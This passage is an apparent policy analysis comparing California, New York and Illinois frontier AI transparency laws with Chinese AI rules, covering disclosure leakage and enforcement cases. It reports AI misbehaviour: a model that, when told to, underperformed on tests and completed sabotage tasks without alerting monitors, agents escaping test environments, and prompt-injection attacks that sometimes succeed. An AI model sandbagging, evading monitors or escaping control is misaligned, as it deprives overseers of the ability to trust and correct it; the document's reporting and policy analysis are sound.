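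Other duties apply after release. Since September 2025, Chinese rules have required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, some visible to users and some hidden in the file. Cybersecurity rules that took effect that November give most network operators four hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. The Chinese cybersecurity rules mainly cover hacks, data leaks and outages. If a model deceived its developer without causing any of these, the developer might not have to report it in China but could have to in California.

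China also amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect on January 1, 2026, the same day as SB 53. Zhang and colleagues report that the new text mentions monitoring and assessing AI risks and overseeing AI security. These are mostly general aims for the government, and they don't require developers to run a specific test or publish a report.

### Chinese rules on catastrophic risk

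Chinese authorities take catastrophic AI risk seriously, at least in official statements and plans. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for systems to give early warning of AI risks and respond to emergencies. The national emergency plan released that February listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

The most relevant guidance is in two nonbinding documents from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, published jointly with the national computer emergency response team, deals with models that help people build weapons of mass destruction or that escape human control, two of the main dangers in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Its emergency guidelines, issued in September 2025, sort incidents into ten types and four severity levels and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

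Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, also pledged in December 2024 to assess models for safety before release. A revised pledge in July 2025 added stronger assessment of misuse in "frontier fields," and five more companies signed it. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models could copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it didn't publish the results. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer that runs such tests under its framework to publish at least a summary of the results.

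The nearest Chinese equivalent to a frontier AI framework is a template that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines," at which a developer should add safeguards, and "red lines," at which it may need to restrict a model's development or release. Companies do not have to follow it. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues recommended that China make such frameworks and catastrophic-risk tests mandatory, which suggests that it had not yet done so. China may have moved closer to requiring them since then.

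| Chinese measure | Binding? | Applies before release? | Main concern | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Yes | Yes, for public services in mainland China | Political content, discrimination, individual rights | Names of approved services, but no assessments |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Officially no | Yes, and afterward | Content and service reliability | The standard, but no company's results |
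| Labeling rules, 2025 | Yes | No, they apply to what models produce | Deception | The visible labels |
| Cybersecurity incident rules, 2025 | Yes | No | Hacks, leaks and outages | Usually nothing |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, 2026 | Yes | No specific AI review | Network security, with general language on AI risk | No company safety reports |
| TC260 governance framework | No | Partly | Many risks, including weapons and loss of control | No company safety reports |
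| TC260 emergency guidelines | No | Partly, through advance preparation | Security incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks | No company incident reports |
| Company pledges, 2024 and 2025 | No | Yes | Safety testing and misuse | Whatever the company chooses to publish |

### The two sets of duties compared

The state laws and the Chinese rules overlap little. The states require developers to publish documents about rare disasters, while China's binding rules mostly require them to show privately that a product will behave acceptably in everyday use.

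| Duty | California, New York and Illinois | China |
|---|---|---|
| Get approval before release | No | Yes, for most public chatbots in mainland China |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes, for large frontier developers; from 2028 in Illinois | No; voluntary models exist |
| Assess a model at release | Published summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Private assessment, mainly of content and service security |
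| Report incidents | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in the other two | Within four hours for most operators, for serious cybersecurity incidents |
| Report risks from internal use | Yes, confidentially | No equivalent in the Interim Measures |
| Control political content | No | Yes |
| Label AI-generated content | Not in these laws | Yes |
| Main sanction | Fines of up to $1–3 million per violation | Fines, and regulators can suspend a service |

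Nobody appears to have estimated the dollar cost of both sets of duties, so it isn't possible to say exactly which costs more. For a company launching a chatbot in its home market, the Chinese rules look clearly more burdensome. The company must get approval, filter political content for as long as the service runs, and label the model's output. A large American developer has to write more about catastrophic risk, but much of that writing summarizes tests it already runs.

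The comparison is less favorable to the state laws when the two countries' companies compete for customers outside China. If Moonshot posts a model for Cursor to download, Cursor doesn't have to wait for China's review of Moonshot's public chatbot, and the state laws probably don't apply to the model either. Anthropic, however, must publish a risk summary when it sells Cursor a new model. This difference is the best support for the third premise. But Moonshot still has to go through the Chinese review if it wants to serve the public at home, and the summary requirement doesn't make Anthropic wait for anyone's permission.

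The claim that Chinese developers bear no comparable costs is therefore wrong for any company that serves the Chinese public, although Chinese developers avoid most of the costs that the US state laws impose. Meeting China's requirements is little evidence that a model is safe, because a company can spend months satisfying the censors without checking whether its model could help someone make a pathogen. Those months still take staff time and delay sales, which is evidence against the idea that regulation handicaps only American developers.

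## What disclosures reveal to a foreign rival

The leakage version of the China-competition objection depends on whether a rival can learn anything useful from the documents that American companies publish or file, not on compliance costs or how strictly China regulates its own developers.

*Leakage* means information that a rival gains because of the law, could not readily get otherwise, and can use. A test score that a company already advertises isn't leakage, because the rival would have seen it anyway. The name of an internal safety committee may be new to a rival, but it isn't leakage either, because the rival can't use it. A rival can use information either to build a stronger model or to attack an American one, for example by stealing its weights or getting around its safeguards. A description of how a company encrypts its weights might conceivably help someone steal them, though it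 can't help anyone train a model.

### What the laws make companies disclose

The information that might leak falls into five kinds, and the laws treat them very differently.

| Kind of information | Do the laws require it? | Who sees it? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk procedures | Yes, in the frontier AI framework | The public |
| Capability results | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | The public for released models; state officials for models in internal use |
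| Security arrangements | Yes, how the company protects unreleased weights | The public, apart from redactions |
| Incident details | The date, a short description, and why the incident qualifies | State officials; lawmakers and the governor get a yearly summary without names |
| Training methods | No | Nobody, through these laws |

Training methods would be the most valuable information to a company trying to catch up, and the three laws don't require developers to disclose them. SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, lists everything a transparency report must contain, and the list doesn't include the model's size, design, training data or algorithms. A report does reveal that the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, but that will surprise nobody in the industry. A separate California law requires developers to post documentation about their training data, and repealing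 SB 53 would leave that law in place. DeepSeek voluntarily publishes the number of active parameters in its V4 model, which is more than SB 53 would require it to disclose about the model's design.

The timing of disclosure also limits what a rival can learn from it. A transparency report isn't due until the company makes the model available to others. By then a rival can usually get an account and test the model, which will reveal more about its abilities than a summary can.

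### Redactions and confidential filings

Under SB 53, a company may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to Cal OES and are exempt from California's public-records law. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made companies publish their risk assessments for internal models, but lawmakers replaced that requirement with confidential summaries. Only staff with "a specific need to know" may read these summaries. Officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security.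 The legislature justified the secrecy by finding that publishing these documents could threaten public safety or interfere with incident response.

The yearly summary from Cal OES leaves out companies' names, but they may be easy to guess when the law covers only five to eight large developers, especially if there was just one incident that year. The law bars the summary from including anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, so a reader who guessed the name still shouldn't learn much that is useful.

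New York and Illinois copied California's redaction rule but changed some of the provisions around it. New York's version is in the amended RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the framework must describe | How the company "approaches" each topic | "In detail," how the company "handles" each topic | How the company "approaches" each topic |
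| Who may read internal-use summaries | Staff with a specific need to know | Staff authorized to know | Staff with a specific need to know |
| Weighing secrecy before sharing incident reports | Officials must do so | Officials may do so | Officials must do so |
| Who outside the company sees unredacted documents | Nobody, as a matter of routine | Nobody, as a matter of routine | The independent auditor |
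| Further publication | None | The state office may consider requiring it | A redacted audit report and a summary |

New York's secrecy rules are the loosest of the three. The New York office can pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies, though the summaries remain exempt from the state's public-records law. The statute also appears to contain a drafting mistake, because it exempts internal-use summaries filed under section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. Someone could try to use this mistake to obtain the summaries, but a court would probably recognize what the legislature meant, and the public-records law separately protects trade secrets.

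The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to unredacted documents because they can't check a company's compliance from redacted ones. But the company can make auditors work on its premises, forbid them to take notes or copies, and bind them to confidentiality. It then publishes the audit report with redactions, and the copy it sends the state may have the same redactions. If officials get an unredacted version or the auditor's working papers, both are exempt from the state's Freedom of Information Act.

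### OpenAI's framework, passage by passage

These rules matter only if the documents contain something worth hiding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a good one to check. OpenAI wrote it to satisfy both SB 53 and the European Union's code for AI developers, so the company would have had reason to publish something similar even without the California law.

The longest part defines risk tiers, or levels of dangerous ability. In the top tier for hacking, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. For biological and chemical weapons, the middle tier is a model that gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and the top tier includes one that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. A rival can learn from these passages what OpenAI worries about, but not how to build a model with any of these abilities.

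OpenAI says it tests models against performance levels set in advance. It doesn't give the levels or name the tests in this document, so a competitor couldn't use it to reproduce the evaluation, let alone the model.

Some admissions might interest an attacker. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and says it is still working out how to assess the risk. Someone planning an influence operation might conclude that testing is weak there. OpenAI also says its safeguards against weapons are mainly for biological and chemical threats, not nuclear or radiological ones, but it explains that someone building a bomb would still need fissile material and classified knowledge. Both admissions are much more useful to a reader judging the company's safety work than to an attacker, who could learn more by testing ChatGPT directly.

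OpenAI's security section is the most likely place for a real leak. It lists encryption, multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person for access to weights, detailed logs, limits on how fast staff can query unreleased models, and restrictions on outgoing network traffic. These are standard controls that a competent spy would expect. OpenAI doesn't say which products it uses, where it stores the weights, who can approve access, or how much traffic would set off an alarm.

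Companies also published this kind of information before the law required it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, compares 12 companies' policies and finds that protecting model weights is a common feature. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published four months before Newsom signed SB 53, describes controls on outgoing bandwidth and a requirement that two people authorize access to weights.

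The OpenAI framework has no marked redactions because the company wrote it in such general terms that there was little to redact.

### The GPT-6 Astra system card

Transparency reports are more specific because each one covers a particular model. According to its framework, OpenAI publishes details of its risk assessments in system cards, which SB 53 accepts as transparency reports. OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 with what was then its most capable public model.

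A rival would learn little from the section on training. OpenAI says it used diverse datasets, filtered them, and trained the model through reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. Chinese laboratories have been doing all of this since at least early 2025.

The overview says that Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A rival can learn from this that such a model is possible, but OpenAI was also using Astra's abilities to sell it. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. The page also advertises 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, though no safety law requires a company to publish a mathematics score.

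OpenAI also reports that it trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that tries to trick models into following malicious instructions. Of the details in these passages, this comes closest to a useful training method. A Chinese developer could use the idea to make its own model harder to trick. But OpenAI had already described GPT-Red in its system card for GPT-5.6, and knowing that the method works is much less helpful than having the attacker model itself.

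The results may be of some use to attackers. In tests where a web page or other outside material contained hidden instructions, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks on average, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. Roughly one attack in 480 still worked, which gives an attacker who can try thousands of times a reason to keep going. But such an attacker would find this out without reading the card.

The most sensitive passage is about monitoring. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to evade monitoring, could underperform on tests without being caught and could sometimes complete sabotage tasks without alerting the company's internal monitors. An insider or a hacker in control of the model inside OpenAI might want to know that. The passage is also one of the most important warnings in the card, because a model that misbehaved without being told to could exploit the same weakness. Redacting it would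 hide a serious safety problem from everybody else just to keep a little information from a hypothetical intruder.

| Passage | Would it help build a stronger model? | Would it help an attacker? | Was it already public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework: risk tiers | No | Hardly | Partly, in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework |
| Framework: limits of testing for manipulation | No | Slightly | Unclear |
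| Framework: security controls | No | Slightly | Similar controls were, in other companies' documents |
| Card: training | No | No | Yes |
| Card: hacking ability | Slightly, by showing what is possible | Hardly | OpenAI advertised it at launch |
| Card: GPT-Red | Slightly, mostly by making it safer | Slightly | Yes, in the GPT-5.6 card |
| Card: evading monitors | No | Yes, for someone already inside | Probably not |

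OpenAI included much of the card for reasons other than SB 53. For example, it reports how Astra treats users under 18 and handles harmful requests that include images, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. If a rival learned something from those pages, weakening the state laws wouldn't have prevented it.

The two documents contain almost nothing that would help a company build a stronger model and isn't easily found elsewhere, though they contain a little that might help an attacker. Other developers' documents could reveal more, but those developers are equally free to stay general. xAI's framework, which took effect in June (xAI 2026), names the security standard the company follows and mentions encryption, access controls and real-time monitoring, with about as little detail as OpenAI gives.

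### How Chinese developers already learn from American ones

A much more productive way to learn from a rival is to distill its models' reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out on its way to an answer. In the same framework, xAI says it guards against large-scale distillation of these traces because distillation can quickly reproduce advanced capabilities with far less computation.

Distillation is simple in principle. A developer opens accounts to use a stronger model, sends it many questions and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning. It then trains its own model to produce similar answers. The weaker model can pick up skills that cost the stronger model's developer a great deal of money, although the copy usually falls short of the original. The developer doing the copying needs access to the stronger model and a large number of its answers, but doesn't need a safety report.

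As evidence, xAI cites the paper that introduced DeepSeek's R1 model. It describes how DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning produced with R1. The paper shows that distillation works, not that DeepSeek copied an American model. The most useful technical tip in xAI's framework therefore came from a Chinese company.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in order to copy it. Anthropic competes with these companies, but its figures suggest how much data such copying involves. A system card might contain a few dozen sample answers, which would be nearly worthless as training data.

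Foreign rivals can also learn legally from research papers. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models. Chinese laboratories have built on it ever since, and American laboratories also read Chinese papers. A good paper explains a method well enough for others to repeat it, which safety reports rarely do.

Hiring can transfer knowledge that never appears in print. In early 2025 ByteDance hired Yonghui Wu, a longtime Google researcher, to help lead its work on AI models. Experienced researchers know which promising ideas failed and how to fix a training run going wrong. They can legally use their general skills in a new job without taking any documents.

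In 2024 federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working with two Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Stealing a model's weights would be worse, because the thief could run the model immediately. SB 53 requires a company to report such a theft only if someone is hurt, but it also requires large developers to publish how they protect their weights and to follow what they publish. The law may therefore prevent more leakage through theft than it causes through disclosure.

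A Chinese company that wanted to narrow a seven-month gap would gain more from one experienced engineer or a few thousand fraudulent accounts than from every framework published under SB 53. The law could still cause a small leak, and that would count as leakage. But the leakage version of the objection also depends on the information helping China catch up, and there is little sign that it does.

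### Where leakage is most plausible

Capability results could matter most to Chinese developers when they can't test a model themselves because it isn't generally available. A company that gives a powerful model to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, must still publish a summary of its risk assessments, and Chinese developers could learn from it roughly what the model can do. A company needn't publish a report when it shares a model with outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it.

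A rival sometimes benefits greatly from knowing that something can be done, because it can then decide where to put its researchers and chips. OpenAI announced its o1 reasoning model in September 2024, with charts showing that performance improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. DeepSeek released R1, which works similarly, four months later. DeepSeek may well have been working on the idea already, but the announcement can only have encouraged it. OpenAI made the announcement voluntarily, a year before SB 53 became law. A company that wanted to keep a breakthrough secret would now have to disclose something about it if it changed the catastrophic risk, although the company could leave out how it achieved the breakthrough.

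Security descriptions are a bigger worry in New York than in California because New York requires them to be detailed. A spy could learn whom to bribe from a framework that explained exactly how staff get permission to copy weights. An intelligence service could also compare successive versions of a framework, and the company's published reasons for each change, to see which protections had recently become stronger or weaker. But a company may redact anything necessary to protect its cybersecurity, so if it published details that helped someone steal its weights, the fault would be its own.

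The confidential files are the hardest problem, since they may describe models that nobody outside the company knows about. A summary of risks from internal use could reveal that an unreleased model can carry out a particular kind of attack, or that the company's monitoring often fails. From 2027, five large developers filing every three months in all three states would send 60 of these summaries a year, and officials may make more copies when they share them.

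California collects its reports through a secure portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a web page of the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center. The center is a sensible place for them, but state agencies make mistakes. In 2022, California's Department of Justice accidentally exposed the personal information of roughly 192,000 applicants for concealed-carry permits. Foreign spies would have reason to target the AI reports, and a state office is probably easier to break into than a well-defended AI company.

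A break-in would yield much less, though, because the state holds summaries rather than weights or code, and SB 53 doesn't require the summaries to explain how the company trained the model. A developer can describe a danger in two pages without including anything that would help a rival build a better model. The remaining risk is a reason to store the summaries carefully, but it doesn't justify ending their collection. The states could reduce it by agreeing to keep one copy between them, or by deleting old summaries once they are no longer useful.

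### When companies hide too much

If the law protects secrets too well, the public may get a document with nothing useful in it. California lets the developer decide what to redact without an official's approval. The developer must explain each redaction, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction," so it can sometimes keep the explanation secret too. It must keep the unredacted text for five years, but no agency routinely sees that text.

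The attorney general could still challenge an unnecessary redaction, but the office would first have to suspect that it hid something it shouldn't, which is hard to judge from the outside. Withheld material can matter a lot. METR's reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from a public risk report and came away with a lower opinion of the company's monitoring.

A company can also avoid redactions by being vague, as OpenAI's framework shows. Readers can see a redaction and the company must give a reason for it, but a sentence about "appropriate" safeguards can leave out the same details without notice or explanation. Lawyers have another reason to prefer vague wording because, as Transformer points out, courts could use published safety policies to decide what counts as reasonable care if someone sues. New York's demand for detail partly addresses this vagueness, so the same wording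 that raises the risk of leakage also makes the framework more useful.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the first version of New York's RAISE Act required large developers to show their unredacted safety protocols to the state's homeland security division and attorney general. Lawmakers dropped this requirement when they adopted California's text. Illinois's law adds some outside scrutiny through auditors, but state officials may still see only the redacted report.

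Given the definition of leakage, it seems reasonable to let a company hide the layout of its network or the exact trigger for an alarm, which an attacker could use and the public doesn't need. It should be much harder for the company to hide that its monitors missed a model's sabotage in testing, because that information would do very little to help a rival build a better model but would help the public a good deal in judging whether this one is safe.

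State officials could check where a company had drawn that line without storing more secret files on government servers, where they could be stolen. Illinois already lets a company require auditors to read unredacted material on its premises and leave without copies. A few state inspectors could judge the redactions if they had access on the same terms. They would have to work partly from memory, but they would learn much more than they can from redacted documents.

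## Holding developers to their published commitments

A transparency law that costs little and helps no foreign rival still needs to do some good at home. One benefit its supporters expect is *public accountability*, in which a developer says publicly what it will do, outsiders check whether it does so, and the developer faces consequences if it doesn't.

Before SB 53, a company that broke a voluntary promise already risked bad press and perhaps a lawsuit for deceiving its customers. But it could also stop publishing promises, or drop an inconvenient one and hope nobody noticed. SB 53 takes away both options and applies to the company's large competitors too, so a company that makes careful promises no longer competes with large companies that publish nothing.

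Without such a duty, companies have good reason to keep quiet. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California. The opening pages of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) consist largely of the companies' own warnings, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly." A lawyer who read those pages might well advise executives to say less. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to discuss these risks in interviews, but a large developer would still have to publish its framework and risk summaries.

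The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, makes a related argument in defense of AB 2013, California's separate law on training data. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies control what the public knows about their AI systems, and that transparency laws can break that monopoly.

Holding developers to their published commitments doesn't require cooperation from China. If OpenAI promises to rate the dangers of each new model, outsiders can check whether it does, regardless of what DeepSeek publishes. Competition may tempt an American company to promise less, but outsiders can still check whether it keeps the promises it makes.

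### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

On September 14, 2026, eleven days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the nonprofit Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year, citing OpenAI's own documents as evidence.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, says the company will assess each new model in four categories: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI will then give the model a tier from one to three in each category, and it has committed to safeguards for each tier. But *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and Astra in September without giving any of them a tier in any category.

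OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations.

This is a fair answer for hacking. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", the highest level in the older policy, which probably tells the public as much as a tier would. But the Midas Project says the older policy has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI had studied part of that danger, because Astra's system card reports whether the model could sabotage tasks without alerting the company's monitors. OpenAI didn't say which tier the results put Astra in, so readers can't tell which safeguards it had promised to apply.

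OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but that wouldn't fully solve its legal problem, because SB 53 requires large developers releasing a model to summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments they make under their frameworks. Either OpenAI assessed loss of control under the new framework and apparently left the result out of its reports, or it didn't and seems to have violated the framework. Its best defense is that the older assessments were the promised ones under another name, which a court might accept for some categories but not others.

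The first two steps of accountability worked well here. OpenAI made a specific promise, and a small nonprofit needed only public documents to find an apparent breach. The third step hasn't followed, since no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegation.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, did sue OpenAI that autumn, but over the Hugging Face hack. His office announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to its notice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta filed the lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16.

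The California Attorney General sued under laws older than SB 53. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code that lets officials act against a public nuisance. Neither the title page nor the opening allegations cite SB 53.

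The case still depends partly on what OpenAI told the public. Bonta alleges that the company gave assurances that its monitoring was robust and its test environments were secure, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also says it broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's business practices and impose civil penalties, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026).

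OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and that the suit singled it out for something every major laboratory had found (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The second point could help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than anyone else, but it doesn't answer the charge that the company misled people about its precautions.

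Bonta had good reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the hack, and it penalizes a company for breaking its published framework, not an unpublished internal policy. Its penalty clause provides only for fines, whereas the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law let a court order a company to change how it works. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are at most $2,500 per violation, so it takes 400 violations to match SB 53's maximum for one, but a court may find a great many violations in one misleading campaign.

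SB 53 could still come into the case indirectly, since a practice that breaks another statute can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. But so far, California's biggest action against an AI developer over safety provides little evidence of whether SB 53 works.

California could already punish a company for misleading the public in statements it chose to make, so a critic could argue that the suit makes SB 53 unnecessary. But the Unfair Competition Law doesn't require a developer to describe its safeguards, and it is much easier to prove that a company broke a specific written commitment than that it gave a misleading impression of being careful.

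The two kinds of law can work together, but legislators have to supply the details. The think tank LawAI points out that AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" of training data without specifying how detailed it must be, and has no enforcement provision of its own. The attorney general would probably have to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 is clearer because it lists what a framework must cover and sets a penalty for breaking it.

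### What a subpoena got, and what METR saw

Bonta had much more power to get information than the Midas Project did, but he still complained about how little he received. By his account, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it refused to give detailed information on all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes Bonta's complaint as an accusation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation.

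OpenAI disputes that account. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports Pusateri's statement that the company had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to share information. The lawsuit came less than seven weeks after the subpoena that Bonta's office announced, which isn't long for a dispute over documents. A court may yet order OpenAI to hand over more. Even so, an outsider without a subpoena has little hope of checking what a company says about its internal tests.

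METR examined Anthropic more closely. On October 20, 2026, it published a review of the part of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. *Misalignment* means that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its alignment training, which is meant to give a model the intended aims. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that a higher risk would have shown up.

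It matters why the risk is low, because the reason may not apply to the next model. Good training and working monitors might also keep a more capable successor safe, but if a model is safe because it lacks certain skills, the next one may have them. A reader who saw only Anthropic's conclusion could easily have been more reassured than the evidence justified.

The examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many developers depend on one AI system to watch another, or on written instructions telling a model how to behave. If a company says only that it monitors its models, the public doesn't learn how often the monitors miss something.

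Anthropic deserves some credit for letting reviewers see material that made it look worse, but another company could refuse. SB 53 requires large developers to say to what extent outside evaluators took part in their assessments, and a developer could truthfully answer that none did.

### Companies can rewrite their promises

Critics' best example of how easily a company can withdraw a promise also comes from Anthropic. In February 2026, it dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In November, more than 1,000 people signed a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The Next Web reported that the organizers cited the February decision and that the signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster.

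Anthropic's decision has a reasonable defense. A careful developer that stops while less careful ones carry on may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone much safer. Anthropic also later delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, so a company may still slow down without a commitment to pause. But that delay was voluntary, and nobody could have held Anthropic to a commitment it had already dropped.

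SB 53 wouldn't have stopped the change even if the commitment had been in a framework that the law covers. The law requires a developer to keep its commitments but lets it change them if it explains why.

Legislators could require companies to keep their promises for longer, say a year. That would prevent a company from dropping a safeguard just as it became expensive. But it would also give the company's lawyers a strong reason to keep promises vague, and could force the company to keep using a test that researchers had since found useless. Public notice of each change seems a sensible compromise, though the 30 days that SB 53 allows is too long when companies release models every few months. Notice before the change takes effect would be much better.

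A more serious weakness is that SB 53 is harsher on a company that promises a lot than on one that promises little. OpenAI exposed itself to the Midas Project's complaint by creating four categories and three tiers. A company that promised only to "assess risks as appropriate" would have been nearly impossible to catch in a violation. Developers will notice, and their next frameworks may be vaguer.

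The law limits the problem by listing ten topics that a framework must address, so a company can't leave out the difficult ones. Readers can also compare frameworks, and a company that sets no clear thresholds will look bad if its rivals do. New York's demand for detail should help too. If these pressures are too weak, the remedy is a minimum safety standard, which would be a much more intrusive law.

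The speed of AI progress is another reason to put off such a law. *Regulating the Frontier*, an October report from the market-minded American Enterprise Institute, favored starting with disclosure for this reason. Officials who wrote a detailed safety standard today would have to guess which tests will matter in two years. A disclosure law would leave that guess to the companies and let everyone else see how accurate it was.

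### Claims that outsiders can't test

Research on other disclosure laws gives reasons for doubt. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways that laws on training data, such as AB 2013, can fail. In a specification gap, the law requires information that doesn't serve the law's purpose. In an enforcement gap, nobody makes sure the information is accurate. In an impact gap, accurate information changes neither what companies do nor what the public understands.

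Commitments about training data are especially hard to enforce, because it is extremely difficult to work out from a finished model what data its developer used. Some safety claims are easier to check.

| What a developer might claim | Evidence needed to check it | Who can get that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It gave a new model a risk tier | The system card | Anyone |
| A released model usually refuses dangerous requests | Tests of the model | Anyone with access to it |
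| It closely monitors models during internal tests | Logs and interviews with staff | The attorney general, by subpoena; auditors in Illinois, from 2028 |
| The overall risk of catastrophe is low | Unpublished test results and the reasoning behind the conclusion | Outside reviewers the company lets in |

SB 53 works best on the first two kinds of claim. The Hugging Face case and METR's review both concerned the harder kinds. Whistleblowers may sometimes help, but someone outside the company also needs regular access to its evidence.

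Illinois's yearly audits partly provide it. If such an audit had examined OpenAI's releases in 2026, the auditor could have asked which tier staff assigned to Astra, when they assigned it, and what evidence they used. The auditor would then have found a reporting problem if OpenAI had done the work without publishing it, or a broken commitment if it hadn't done the work. The public would have learned which, unless the company redacted the finding.

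But an Illinois auditor checks only compliance, whereas METR asked whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. A company with weak monitoring could pass the audit by describing the monitoring accurately and following that description. Illinois would therefore do little about inadequate commitments, though it would catch more broken commitments than California does.

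Auditors also have incentives to be lenient. Even an auditor with no financial stake in the company may hesitate to write a damning report if it hopes to be hired again the next year. Few people have the skills to audit a frontier laboratory, and many of them have worked for one or would like to.

Two California bills deal with the quality of auditors and the standards they apply. The 2025 draft of AB 1405 would require auditors of AI systems to enroll with a state agency, which would publish their details and accept reports of auditor misconduct. The bill wouldn't require frontier developers to hire auditors.

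The 2025 draft of SB 813 went further. The state would approve private organizations to certify that a developer had taken adequate steps against risk, and certification would give the developer some protection in lawsuits over harm its model had caused. These certifiers could judge whether the safeguards were good enough, which an Illinois auditor doesn't have to do. But developers would look for the most lenient certifier, and people harmed by a certified model might find it harder to win compensation. The state would also have to watch the certifiers closely, so it would need some of the same expertise that the bill hoped to find in the private sector.

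Illinois has the better design for checking whether developers keep their promises. A developer that passes the audit gets only a report confirming that it passed, so the attorney general and injured people are still free to sue. California could copy this design without first settling the harder question of what counts as safe enough.

### Whether anyone acts on the information

Disclosures may have no effect even when they are accurate. Shen and colleagues cite research by Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who found that most people can't understand or use the large amount of information that disclosure laws produce. Shen and colleagues also cite a study of 18 disclosure policies, in which Archon Fung and coauthors found that poor information and loopholes often made such policies ineffective or counterproductive.

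SB 53 can work even if only a few journalists, researchers, competitors and lawyers read OpenAI's framework, whereas a food label works only if shoppers read it. The Midas Project read the framework and took its findings to a national magazine within days of a major release.

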